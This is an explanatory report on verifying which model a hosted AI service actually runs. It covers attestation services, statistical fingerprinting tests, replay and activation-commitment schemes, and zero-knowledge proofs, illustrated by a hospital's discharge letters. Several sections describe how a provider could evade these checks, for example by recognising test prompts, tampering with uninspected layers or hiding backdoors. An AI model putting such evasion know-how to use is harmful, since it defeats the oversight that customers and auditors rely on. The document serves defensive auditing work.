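Private AI Compute runs Google's models, but customers can run their own workloads in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud environment where several organisations can combine data without revealing it to one another or to Google. Two hospitals, for example, could use it to train a model on both sets of records. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Confidential Space now supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

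If Google both runs the machine and verifies its attestation report, an intruder with enough access at Google could tamper with the workload and approve the resulting report. Lugani and Narjala therefore offer Intel Trust Authority as an alternative verifier, which can check the environment before a customer releases its keys. This makes the verifier separate from the cloud provider, but on Intel hardware, Intel is still checking its own processor.

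In June 2026 DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, announced a service that will independently attest that workloads and computing environments on Google Cloud are authentic and unmodified. DigiCert developed the service with Google over a year, but it neither runs Google's machines nor makes their processors. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes the service as an addition to Google's own attestation. A customer who requires both attestations would be deceived only if both companies were dishonest or mistaken.

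The value of this depends on what DigiCert examines, which its announcement does not explain. If it relies on the same chip signatures as Google, a signature forged with a stolen Intel key would fool both companies. The hospital's own key broker is more independent than either service, but the hospital has to maintain it.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's Private Processing is the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited. Meta designed it so that the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by another company, which means Meta would need that company's cooperation to give one user a special build. The system's original way of tying reports to connections was open to relay attacks. The published audit is valuable because it includes a list of actual faults.

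Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing in 2024, starting with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. It also rents out confidential hardware on which other companies build their own services. One of these companies makes solstone, a journal program. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how solstone checks its server in Microsoft's Azure cloud before sending any text, images or audio. The program verifies the GPU's evidence, AMD's signature on the processor's report, and a fresh statement from the machine's virtual TPM about what software the machine started. It also refuses processor firmware below a minimum version, and it sends nothing if any check fails.

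The solstone developers compile the reference values into the open-source program, so they cannot change what it accepts without releasing a new version. This gives some of the protection of a transparency log, but only if everyone gets the same release, because a developer who could send one user an altered copy of the program could also put a different hash in it. jer and extro acknowledge that their service has gaps they are still working to close.

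On the AWS Nitro System, a customer can obtain a signed report of the software image it started and compare the hash in it with its own. Apple mentions Nitro attestation as one of the few existing mechanisms for checking that the image in production is the one that was inspected. But the customer has to trust AWS, which both designs the Nitro hardware and signs the report. The main outside evidence about the layers below the image is still NCC Group's 2022 design review.

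### What an ordinary model API shows

Most developers use none of these services. They send a prompt to a model's API, the interface through which programs call it, and typically get back an answer, the model's name and a token count, all written by the provider's server. The TLS certificate shows that the connection reached the right company, but not which weights produced the answer.

What is missing is evidence of *computational integrity*, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, express as

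Output = Program(Input)

In the hospital's case, the program is the serving software with the right checkpoint, the input is the doctor's notes and settings, and the output is the letter. PCC provides indirect evidence that the letter came from running that program on that input. The phone verifies which software a node is running before it sends the prompt, then relies on that software to run the right model.

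*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI models in use, based on evidence from four major vendors, and found that none of the vendors' APIs exposes attested inference. It also rated fifteen of the twenty as relying on technology in commercial production. That rating depends on whether a major provider uses the underlying technology, even if API customers don't receive the evidence it produces. For example, a cloud company can sell protected GPUs while its model API returns no attestation report.

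In 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published a design for confidential inference, in which prompts stay encrypted until they reach a protected environment. The design shows how a provider could build such a service, but it doesn't let someone who calls a model today verify anything. A company could also adopt the design to protect its weights from theft without sharing any of the attestation evidence.

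Smaller vendors may open their systems to outside checks before the large providers do. On 16 September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced confidential computing for Model Vault, which runs models on servers reserved for one customer. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Until Cohere publishes it, customers can't check this for themselves.

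Large vendors can do something similar for auditors. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, August 2026) reports on a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite designed to keep both the model's weights and the test questions confidential. An auditor who could do this routinely would not need to give the developer the questions or receive the weights. But this was a trial with one small model, and people who call Gemini through an ordinary API get no such evidence.

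| Service | Evidence given | Who verifies | Published code and audits | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC on Apple chips | Node certificates and measurements that match a public log | The user's device | Images of production builds and some source code; audits of how Apple sets up nodes | Apple |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Attestation with at least two roots of trust for sensitive components; a hardware ledger | The user's device | Open-source host system; Apple has promised all images | Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA |
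| Google Private AI Compute | A public record of server software | Google at launch; Google has announced checks by devices | Hashes of programs; NCC Group's audit | Google and AMD |
| Google Confidential Space | Attestation of the environment | Google or Intel; DigiCert plans separate attestation for Google Cloud | Open-source tools for encrypting prompts | Google, the chip makers and whoever wrote the workload |
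| Meta Private Processing | Attestation, with measurements in another company's ledger | The user's phone | Trail of Bits' audit | Meta and the chip makers |
| solstone on Microsoft Azure | Reports from the processor, virtual TPM and GPU | The user's program | Open-source program with the reference values built in | solstone's developers, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA |
| AWS Nitro System | A report signed by AWS | The customer | NCC Group's review of the design | AWS |
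| Ordinary model API | A model name and a token count | Nobody outside the provider | Usually nothing that customers can match to the running service | The provider and whoever hosts its servers |

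## Can a customer tell from the answers alone that a model was altered?

Customers can test a provider's answers without its help, even if it offers no attestation. Suppose the hospital no longer wants to maintain a server and considers buying access to the same open-weight model from a hosted service. It has its own copy of the weights, which it can run on a computer it trusts, and it wants to know whether the service runs the same weights.

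The hospital has to compare many answers from each model rather than a single answer from each. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so even the genuine model rarely gives the same long answer twice.

### Two piles of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a *two-sample test*. The customer collects one set of answers from the trusted weights and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. The customer then measures the distance between the two sets and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large if both came from the same model.

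Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If A is the average agreement between pairs of answers, then

distance = A(trusted, trusted) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(trusted, service)

Answers from a single model agree about as often across the two sets as within them, so the distance is close to zero.

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "rest" and "walk". The trusted weights give "rest" three times and "walk" once, and the service gives "rest" once and "walk" three times. Half the pairs of answers within each set match, and so do 6 of the 16 pairs across the sets, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. To find how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, the hospital shuffles the eight answers and deals them into two new sets of four. Of the 70 ways to deal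 them, 34 give a distance of 0.25 or more. That is about half, so the hospital has learned almost nothing. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, a split this uneven would come up in fewer than one shuffle in 10,000.

In the main experiment, five models continued 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages. The researchers then lowered the precision of the weights or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would object to that change.

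Swapping in a different model was easier to catch. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

The researchers also tested 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta released. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that the company did not see the results before publication. The services may have changed in the two years since the tests.

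A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. The contract condition that Zhou and colleagues proposed includes an allowance, ε, for harmless numerical differences. An equality test has no such allowance, so it will eventually flag even a trivial difference if the customer collects enough answers. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem in their audit by passing any service that matched either the 16-bit or the 32-bit weights. On a coding task, they found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the gap in accuracy.

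### Fewer false alarms, and part-time cheating

Later tests are designed to avoid rejecting honest providers. A hosted service may add hidden instructions to every prompt, and according to *AgentProv* (2026) this can make a text comparison reject a provider that runs the model it claims. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools the model calls, such as a search engine, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models evaluated. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and rejected none of the 16 honest controls.

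A provider could also cheat only some of the time. If it sends one request in twenty to a cheaper model, about 12 answers in an audit of 250 will come from the wrong model, which will barely change the average. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) therefore scores each answer separately by how improbable it is under the promised model. It corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as a different *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the answers are), and then counts the answers that still look unusually improbable.

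*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) illustrates the remaining errors. Its audit flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time and a small, harmless change of temperature 8% of the time. In all this work, researchers mostly tried their tests on substitutions they had arranged themselves, so the results don't show how well the tests would work against a provider trying to avoid detection.

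### A random number between 1 and 100

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He used such biases to fingerprint models. His test has ten tasks, including naming a colour and tossing a coin, in four languages. He ran it on 165 models and collected about 326,000 responses for less than $35.

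For each question he measured how far apart two sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between answers from different models.

To turn this into a test, he set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected honest claims at the same rate as it wrongly accepted false ones. Both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions, or about 120 queries.

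These rates are good enough to choose which providers to examine more closely, but not to accuse anyone. If 5 providers in 100 cheat, a test with a 7.3% error rate would catch four or five of them and also flag about seven honest ones. A real audit would probably do worse, because Bruckner's honest cases came from two halves of the same collection, while a customer usually has to compare answers from two companies. When he compared answers from two companies, the chance that an honest pair looked more alike than a pair of different models fell from about 97% to 88%. The method also leaves out models that always reason before they answer.

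Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model were unusually far apart, meaning that they exceeded a distance that 95% of pairs of different models also exceed. A pair just above that threshold is still closer than most pairs of different models, so Bruckner overstates the result when he writes that such pairs differ more than two distinct models "typically do". He also found that one vendor's "proprietary" flagship was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. He treats these as statistical findings that may have innocent explanations.

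### The Kimi K2 vendor checks

Many companies sell access to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the model worked better with some providers than with others. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that customers had no easy way to check this, so the company published a test for comparing them.

The test covers tool calls, the structured requests a model makes for other software to do something. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tester sends Moonshot's own set of prompts to a vendor and compares the results with those of the official service, including whether the model called a tool and whether the call had a valid format.

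Much worse results don't prove that a vendor is selling a different model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the genuine K2 weights on vLLM, the serving program the hospital uses, and had no customers to cheat. The developer's setup made 218 valid tool calls on the test, compared with 1,286 for Moonshot's service.

The developer found three bugs. vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text. Empty messages turned into stray characters in the prompt. The part of vLLM that reads tool calls also threw away calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format. The fixes raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text.

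Much of the remaining gap came from extra features in Moonshot's official service. Moonshot corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and it prevents the model from calling tools that the customer hasn't offered. A vendor could therefore run the published weights perfectly and still not match Moonshot.

Another case besides K2 is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a chart from August 2025 in which the model scored 93.3% on a mathematics test at several providers and 36.7% at another.

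Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, list five things that could lie behind such a difference:

- an ordinary engineering difference, such as another serving program
- lower precision that the vendor has not disclosed
- a pool of servers of which only some give altered answers
- a different model under the promised name
- a provider that recognises tests and treats them differently

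Text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. A low score gives the customer a reason to ask questions, which the vendor may be able to answer from its settings and logs.

Moonshot later widened the checks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the K2.6 model, reports that wrong settings for temperature and similar options explained a significant portion of the odd scores. The official service now enforces the right settings for its reasoning mode. The new suite has six parts, including image reading, long mathematical answers and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot also helps developers of serving software fix bugs, gives vendors early access to test models, and plans a public leaderboard.

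Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* claims that the company's service matched Moonshot's official one on these checks for the later K2.5 model. Fireworks benefits if customers believe this, and Moonshot, which also sells access to K2, benefits if rivals score badly. Most of the test is public, so a customer can run it without relying on either company, but a dishonest vendor can also learn which prompts to look out for.

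### A provider that recognises the test

Wu and colleagues describe the trick with a function h(x), the provider's guess about whether prompt x is a test:

- if h(x) = 1, the genuine model answers
- if h(x) = 0, the cheaper model answers

If the test prompts are public, the provider only has to look each one up in a list to recognise it. A secret set works until it leaks or the provider notices which prompts are repeated. Adding a random number to each prompt stops the provider from preparing exact answers, but not from recognising the kind of question.

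Bruckner considers three levels of cheating. An oblivious provider swaps the model without inspecting incoming prompts, and Bruckner's fingerprint should catch this, within the error rates above. A filtering provider sends known test prompts to the genuine model. Bruckner argues that it would struggle to recognise them all, because there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but he leaves testing reworded questions to future work. An emulating provider trains its substitute to copy the genuine model's answers, and he argues that copying them on arbitrary prompts would amount to running the genuine model.

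This last argument is weaker than it looks, because training a cheap model to answer 47 is much easier than training it to write a good discharge letter. A customer can ask only a limited number of questions, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which a model passed as the original after being trained to mimic its answers to a fingerprint's test questions.

The hospital would do better to scatter test prompts among its real requests and make them look like everyday ones, such as notes about invented patients. Asking for the same letter ten times in a row would look suspicious. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids sending the provider repeated requests. The customer gets one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from its own copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them.

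### Models without a public copy

A customer of a closed model can't run the weights itself to get answers for comparison. If it buys access through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, as KBF does. This tests whether the reseller passes on what the developer serves, but not whether the developer serves the model it announced. The customer can also save answers and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this only detects changes, so it would miss a model that was wrong from the start.

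*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no public weights but requires the provider to take part. It uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that some services show beside an answer. An auditor picks a secret list of words for each model, trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries, and later counts how often they appear.

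In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average to 79%, and imitations of the word pattern succeeded 62.9% of the time in the worst case. Even perfect detection would verify only the summary, because a provider could use the promised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

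### Rare mistakes and backdoors

The hospital also worries about alterations that rarely show up in its letters. If an alteration caused a wrong dose in one letter out of a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 test letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and a pharmacist would have to notice it.

A backdoor is even harder to detect. Unless a test prompt contains the trigger, a well-made backdoored model gives the same distribution of answers as the original, so collecting more answers would not help. Wu and colleagues state that even a failed test applies only to the prompts, settings and period it covered, and the same limit applies to a pass.

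A careless saboteur might also change the model's answers on unrelated topics. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. They did not try backdoors, though, and a saboteur could train the model to behave normally except when the trigger appears. The test would find nothing if someone left the weights untouched and edited only the prompts that mention a particular drug.

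### Which of the hospital's worries can this settle?

The hospital can use tests on answers to check whether a hosted service behaves roughly like the promised model on ordinary notes, and whether its behaviour has changed since last month. This can detect the crude forms of cost-cutting, as long as the provider doesn't recognise the tests.

Comparing outputs is also useful on the rented server, where a file's hash would not reveal a change made in memory. The hospital can run its tested checkpoint on a trusted machine and compare the letters it writes with those from the rented server. A large difference would show that something had changed between the stored file and the letters the ward receives, although the cause might be a bug in vLLM.

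A customer can't tell from the answers who read the doctors' notes or which data went into the fine-tuning. Nor can a customer tell whether any single letter is genuine, since even the unaltered model might have written it differently. To check a particular patient's letter, someone has to repeat the computation that produced it, or the provider has to prove that it carried out that computation correctly.

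## Can the provider's computation be rechecked or proved?

The simplest way to recheck a letter is to run the same model on the same notes again and check whether it writes the same letter. The hospital can reproduce the random word choices by recording and reusing the *seed*, the starting value that determines all the random numbers the serving program draws. But even with the same seed, or with the randomness switched off, an honest rerun may produce a different letter.

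### Why honest reruns differ

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, illustrates what this does to addition:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small next to 10²⁰. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. Rounding errors in a language model are usually much smaller, but the model computes almost every number by adding up a long list of products, and the order of the additions can change the last digits.

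The order varies mainly because the load on the server varies, according to an investigation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes. Many people assume the main cause is that a GPU's threads finish at unpredictable times. The load matters because a serving program handles requests in batches, and the GPU may group its additions differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 30. A patient's letter can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other doctors requested one at the same moment.

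These tiny differences matter when two words are almost equally likely. If the model writes "pills" where it previously wrote "tablets", it continues from the new word, and the rest of the letter may diverge. *DiFR* cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers.

Thinking Machines Lab also released *batch-invariant kernels*. A kernel here is a small GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying matrices. These kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, serving software and type of GPU also stay the same, two runs without tampering should match exactly, so even one different word is evidence that something changed.

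The hospital could use this if it had a trusted machine just like the rented one. But a different type of GPU, version of NVIDIA's software or way of splitting the model across GPUs can change the order again. A customer comparing several hosted services can't keep all of these the same, so it needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Replaying a letter with the same random numbers

*DiFR* proposes such a test, called Token-DiFR. It relies on how vLLM and most other modern serving programs choose words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program adds random noise from the seed:

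total = model's score + temperature × noise

It then outputs the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can recreate the noise exactly, so only the model's scores can differ between two runs.

The verifier feeds the notes and the finished letter through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. This prevents one early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. It is also faster than writing a second letter, because the GPU can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. The paper reports a three- to fivefold gain in throughput.

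Suppose that at one position, with a temperature of 1, the verifier calculates these totals:

- "tablets": 2.00 + 0.10 = 2.10
- "pills": 1.50 + 0.59 = 2.09
- "syrup": −1.00 + 0.30 = −0.70

The verifier would choose "tablets". If the provider's letter also has "tablets", the disagreement is zero. If it has "pills", the disagreement is 2.10 − 2.09 = 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "syrup", the disagreement is 2.80, which is too large for rounding to explain. The verifier caps very large values so that a single odd token does not dominate the result, then averages the disagreement over many tokens.

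To set the threshold, the verifier produces text on trusted hardware with the agreed settings and measures how much honest runs disagree. These runs can include every type of GPU the verifier accepts. It then picks a threshold that honest batches rarely exceed. The researchers mostly judged their tests at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the verifier's. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

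The test was weaker when the trusted runs came from a mixture of GPU types. For the largest model, it then couldn't distinguish a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 from the ordinary variation between trusted runs. When the verifier used the same GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A popular Hugging Face program for running models gave results that differed from vLLM's about as much as results with the 8-bit memory did. The researchers left the program out of their main honest group and wrote that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. This is the same decision as choosing ε, the allowance in Zhou and colleagues' definition of an honest service.

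Token-DiFR suits the hospital's rented server well because the hospital has the weights, runs vLLM itself and can choose the seeds. The server also does no extra work. A hosted service would have to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it turns the seed into noise. Otherwise, a customer can only check answers requested at temperature zero, which involve no noise. A dishonest provider could then use the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

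Customers of closed models can't run the test because they don't have the weights. The developer can still run it on its own service to find bugs. *DiFR* mentions one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Even on the rented server, a pass is weak evidence that one particular letter is untampered. After a small alteration, more than 95% of tokens often still match the honest version, so enough evidence accumulates only over a batch. The researchers also haven't tested the method with *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text.

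### Fingerprints from inside the model

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, for every token. They are more informative than the output text because they can differ even where an altered model produces the same word as the original.

Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compresses the activations for a token into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The two sides don't need the same seed for choosing tokens, but the provider has to modify its software and send the compressed numbers with the answer.

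*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) had already introduced a similar fingerprint. It keeps only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. An ordinary hash would be useless because the slightest rounding difference changes it completely. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, 99.2% of the 64 largest activations had exactly the same order of magnitude in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

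Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through their positions and values. In a toy version with two activations, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest values are 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5, the line is y = 2x + 1, and the provider sends only 2 and 1. An honest verifier running the same model finds its own largest values at positions 3 and 5, where the line gives 7 and 11 as expected. If the provider used a different model, the verifier might find a 12 at position 8, where the line gives 17.

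TOPLOC's polynomial takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The verifier accepts it if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude and the finer digits of the others are close enough. In tests with different GPUs, software and ways of splitting the model, no honest run exceeded these limits. TOPLOC also detected every change of model, prompt or precision that its developers tried.

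Later researchers got worse results with TOPLOC. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect small changes such as lower precision. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that TOPLOC had a detection rate of 82.59% against attacks designed to leave the last layer almost unchanged. Each paper promotes a competing method, but the tests in both papers covered harder cases than those run by TOPLOC's developers.

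TOPLOC has been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on text generated by computers that the organisers did not control. The organisers checked a random sample of this text with TOPLOC, paid for valid work and penalised invalid work. They report that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

Neither kind of fingerprint shows whether the model chose the words in the output. Suppose an administrator changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a finished letter and then runs the altered letter through the genuine model to get its activations. The fingerprint is correct for the altered text, so the verifier accepts it. This doesn't save the provider money, because it still has to run the expensive model, but a saboteur isn't trying to save money. Token-DiFR could expose the change, because the verifier's model would probably not have chosen "50" with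 that seed, but the hospital would have to check the largest disagreement in each letter as well as the average.

### The commitment has to come before the question

A verifier could save effort by asking for a fingerprint only when it wants to check an answer, as in SVIP, an earlier method. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that the provider can then serve customers with a cheaper model and run the promised one only when a verifier asks for a fingerprint. The fingerprint is genuine, but it doesn't come from the computation that produced the customers' answers.

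Liu's remedy is to make the provider commit to evidence about every answer before it knows what the verifier will check. At each token, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) translates the model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero, and the provider records the 32 strongest. It puts the records for all the tokens into a hash tree, along with hashes of the prompt and the answer, and sends the tree's root with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions. The provider has to reveal the records for those positions, and the root prevents it from replacing them.

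The verifier compares the opened records with values it measured earlier on the genuine model. In tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, it rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the genuine model's features. A comparable SVIP-style check accepted them. Commitments added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the provider handled 32 requests together. TOPLOC also has the provider commit in advance, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

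But a provider can still serve an answer from one model and commit to features from another. Liu found that this took 97% as long as honest service on the one system tested, so a provider would gain very little by cheating. That deters a provider trying to save money but, again, not a saboteur who can afford to run both models.

### Checking a few steps without a GPU

The verifier needs a GPU and has to run the whole model to check a TOPLOC fingerprint. Baser and colleagues developed TensorCommitments to let a hospital workstation without a GPU check a medical model running in the cloud.

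While it answers, the provider commits to the activations of every layer and sends the hospital a single root. The hospital then chooses which entries to inspect in some of the layers. The provider reveals those entries and the numbers used to compute them, with short proofs that they match the root. The hospital recomputes only those entries, using the published weights. If an entry should be 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 and the provider committed to 7, the check fails. The check allows small differences caused by rounding.

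LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, took 10.165 seconds to produce an answer. The commitments and proofs added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of that time) for the provider, and the check took the verifier about 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The provider's overhead also stayed below 1% on three newer models of 9 to 14 billion parameters. The method detected 96.02% of the attacks on LLaMA2-13B, including some that barely affected the last layer and that TOPLOC tended to miss.

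This doesn't prove that the answer is right. The check still passes if the provider tampers only with layers that the hospital doesn't inspect, or stays within the tolerance. Choosing which layers to inspect is therefore a compromise. Always inspecting the layers that most affect the output is efficient, but a provider who knows the rule can tamper with the others. In the researchers' test, all such attacks went undetected, though only 3.98% of them changed the output. When layers were chosen purely at random, 19.82% of attacks went undetected, and 10.62% of all attacks both went undetected and changed the output.

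TensorCommitments also requires a one-time setup in which somebody generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept them could make false entries match an old root, so the provider should not run the setup alone. Several parties can run it jointly.

### Proving the whole calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. For a language model, the secret can be the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to them, and each proof shows that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given result. A customer of a closed model could check this without receiving the model. An outside auditor could check it without reading the doctor's notes if the proof also keeps the notes secret, though the provider still sees them.

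Producing a proof takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to translate every multiplication in the model into equations over whole numbers, and some of the model's functions have no simple equation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues report that each proof took less than 15 minutes.

Papers that cite zkLLM disagree about what its published times measure. *DiFR* reports that one pass through LLaMA2-13B took 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for the proof. Baser and colleagues also give 803 seconds for proving, and about 4 seconds for checking the proof, but Ong and colleagues treat the 803 seconds as the checking time. If the provider had to repeat both the commitments and the proof for every token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of commitments and more than 18 days of proving.

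*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer of the model its own proof, so the provider can prove the layers in parallel. Commitments tie the output of one layer to the input of the next, so the provider can't prove layer 5 for one calculation and layer 6 for another. For functions without a simple equation, the proof takes the answer from a table of 65,536 values. Using the table had no measurable effect on the quality of the models' predictions. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, a false proof has about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of passing.

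Wang's measurements cover only very small models. Proving one complete layer with a width of 128 (the number of activations per token) took 94.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. At a width of 256, proving a complete layer needed more than the test machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a width of 768, 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Wang estimates that GPUs could prove it in 14 minutes one layer at a time, or in about 2 minutes with 12 GPUs, but did not test this. A 13-billion-parameter model is about a hundred times larger than this version of GPT-2.

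Wang proposes using such proofs for medical and legal decisions that can wait a few minutes, and for later audits. An auditor short of time could check only some layers, as long as it chooses them after the provider has committed to all of them. The proof only goes as far as the model's scores, so the auditor still has to check how the provider used the seed to choose a word from them.

| Method | What a pass shows | Largest model tested | Extra time for the provider | What the verifier needs | Provider it resists |
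|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The words fit a replay with the agreed model, settings and seed | 30 billion parameters | None | Weights, seed and a GPU | One that alters many answers |
| TOPLOC | The agreed model produces these activations for this text | 30 billion | 141 milliseconds per answer on a 13-billion-parameter model | Weights and a GPU | One that wants to avoid running the agreed model |
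| TensorCommitments | The inspected steps are correct within a tolerance | 14 billion | About 0.1 seconds per answer | Weights, an ordinary computer and an honest setup | One that can't predict which steps the verifier will inspect |
| zkLLM | The committed weights produced this result | 13 billion | About 13 minutes per pass, plus commitments | The commitment to the weights and an ordinary computer | One that controls the whole system |
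| NanoZK | The committed weights produced these scores | One layer of width 128; GPT-2 is a projection | 94 seconds for that layer | The commitment to the weights and an ordinary computer | One that controls the whole system |

Even a perfect proof applies only to computation with the committed weights. If an intruder swaps the model before anyone computes the commitment, proofs will still verify, but for the wrong model. The hospital should therefore compute the commitment from its own tested checkpoint.

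### How many letters to recheck

For models of a useful size, replaying a random sample is currently more practical than proving every answer. How well this works depends on how often the provider cheats. Suppose it alters a share f of n answers, the hospital rechecks each answer with probability p, and a recheck catches an altered answer with probability d. Any one answer then exposes the provider with probability f × p × d, so the chance of catching it at least once is

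detection = 1 − (1 − fpd)ⁿ

If the provider alters 1% of answers, the hospital rechecks 1%, and a recheck detects an altered answer 90% of the time, fpd is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00009. The chance of detecting at least one altered answer is then about 59% over 10,000 answers and more than 99.9% over 100,000.

To reach 95%, the hospital needs about 33,000 answers, of which it rechecks about 330. If it rechecks 10% of answers instead of 1%, it still needs about 330 rechecks, but it reaches 95% sooner, after about 3,300 answers. If the provider alters only one answer in a thousand, the hospital needs about 3,300 rechecks.

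If someone alters only one patient's letter, the chance that the hospital catches it is much lower, at p × d, or 0.9%. The hospital would have to recheck every letter to raise this to 90%. It can probably do so, because replaying a letter takes less computation than writing it, but a service with millions of users may not want to. That service could recheck all the answers that carry the most risk, such as those that mention a dose, and a sample of the rest.

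Rechecks can also raise false alarms. Out of 10,000 letters, the hospital would recheck about 100 and expect to find 0.9 altered ones. If a recheck wrongly flags 1% of unaltered letters, it also produces about one false alarm, so any given alarm is about as likely to be false as true. The hospital should replay a flagged letter on another trusted machine before accusing anyone.

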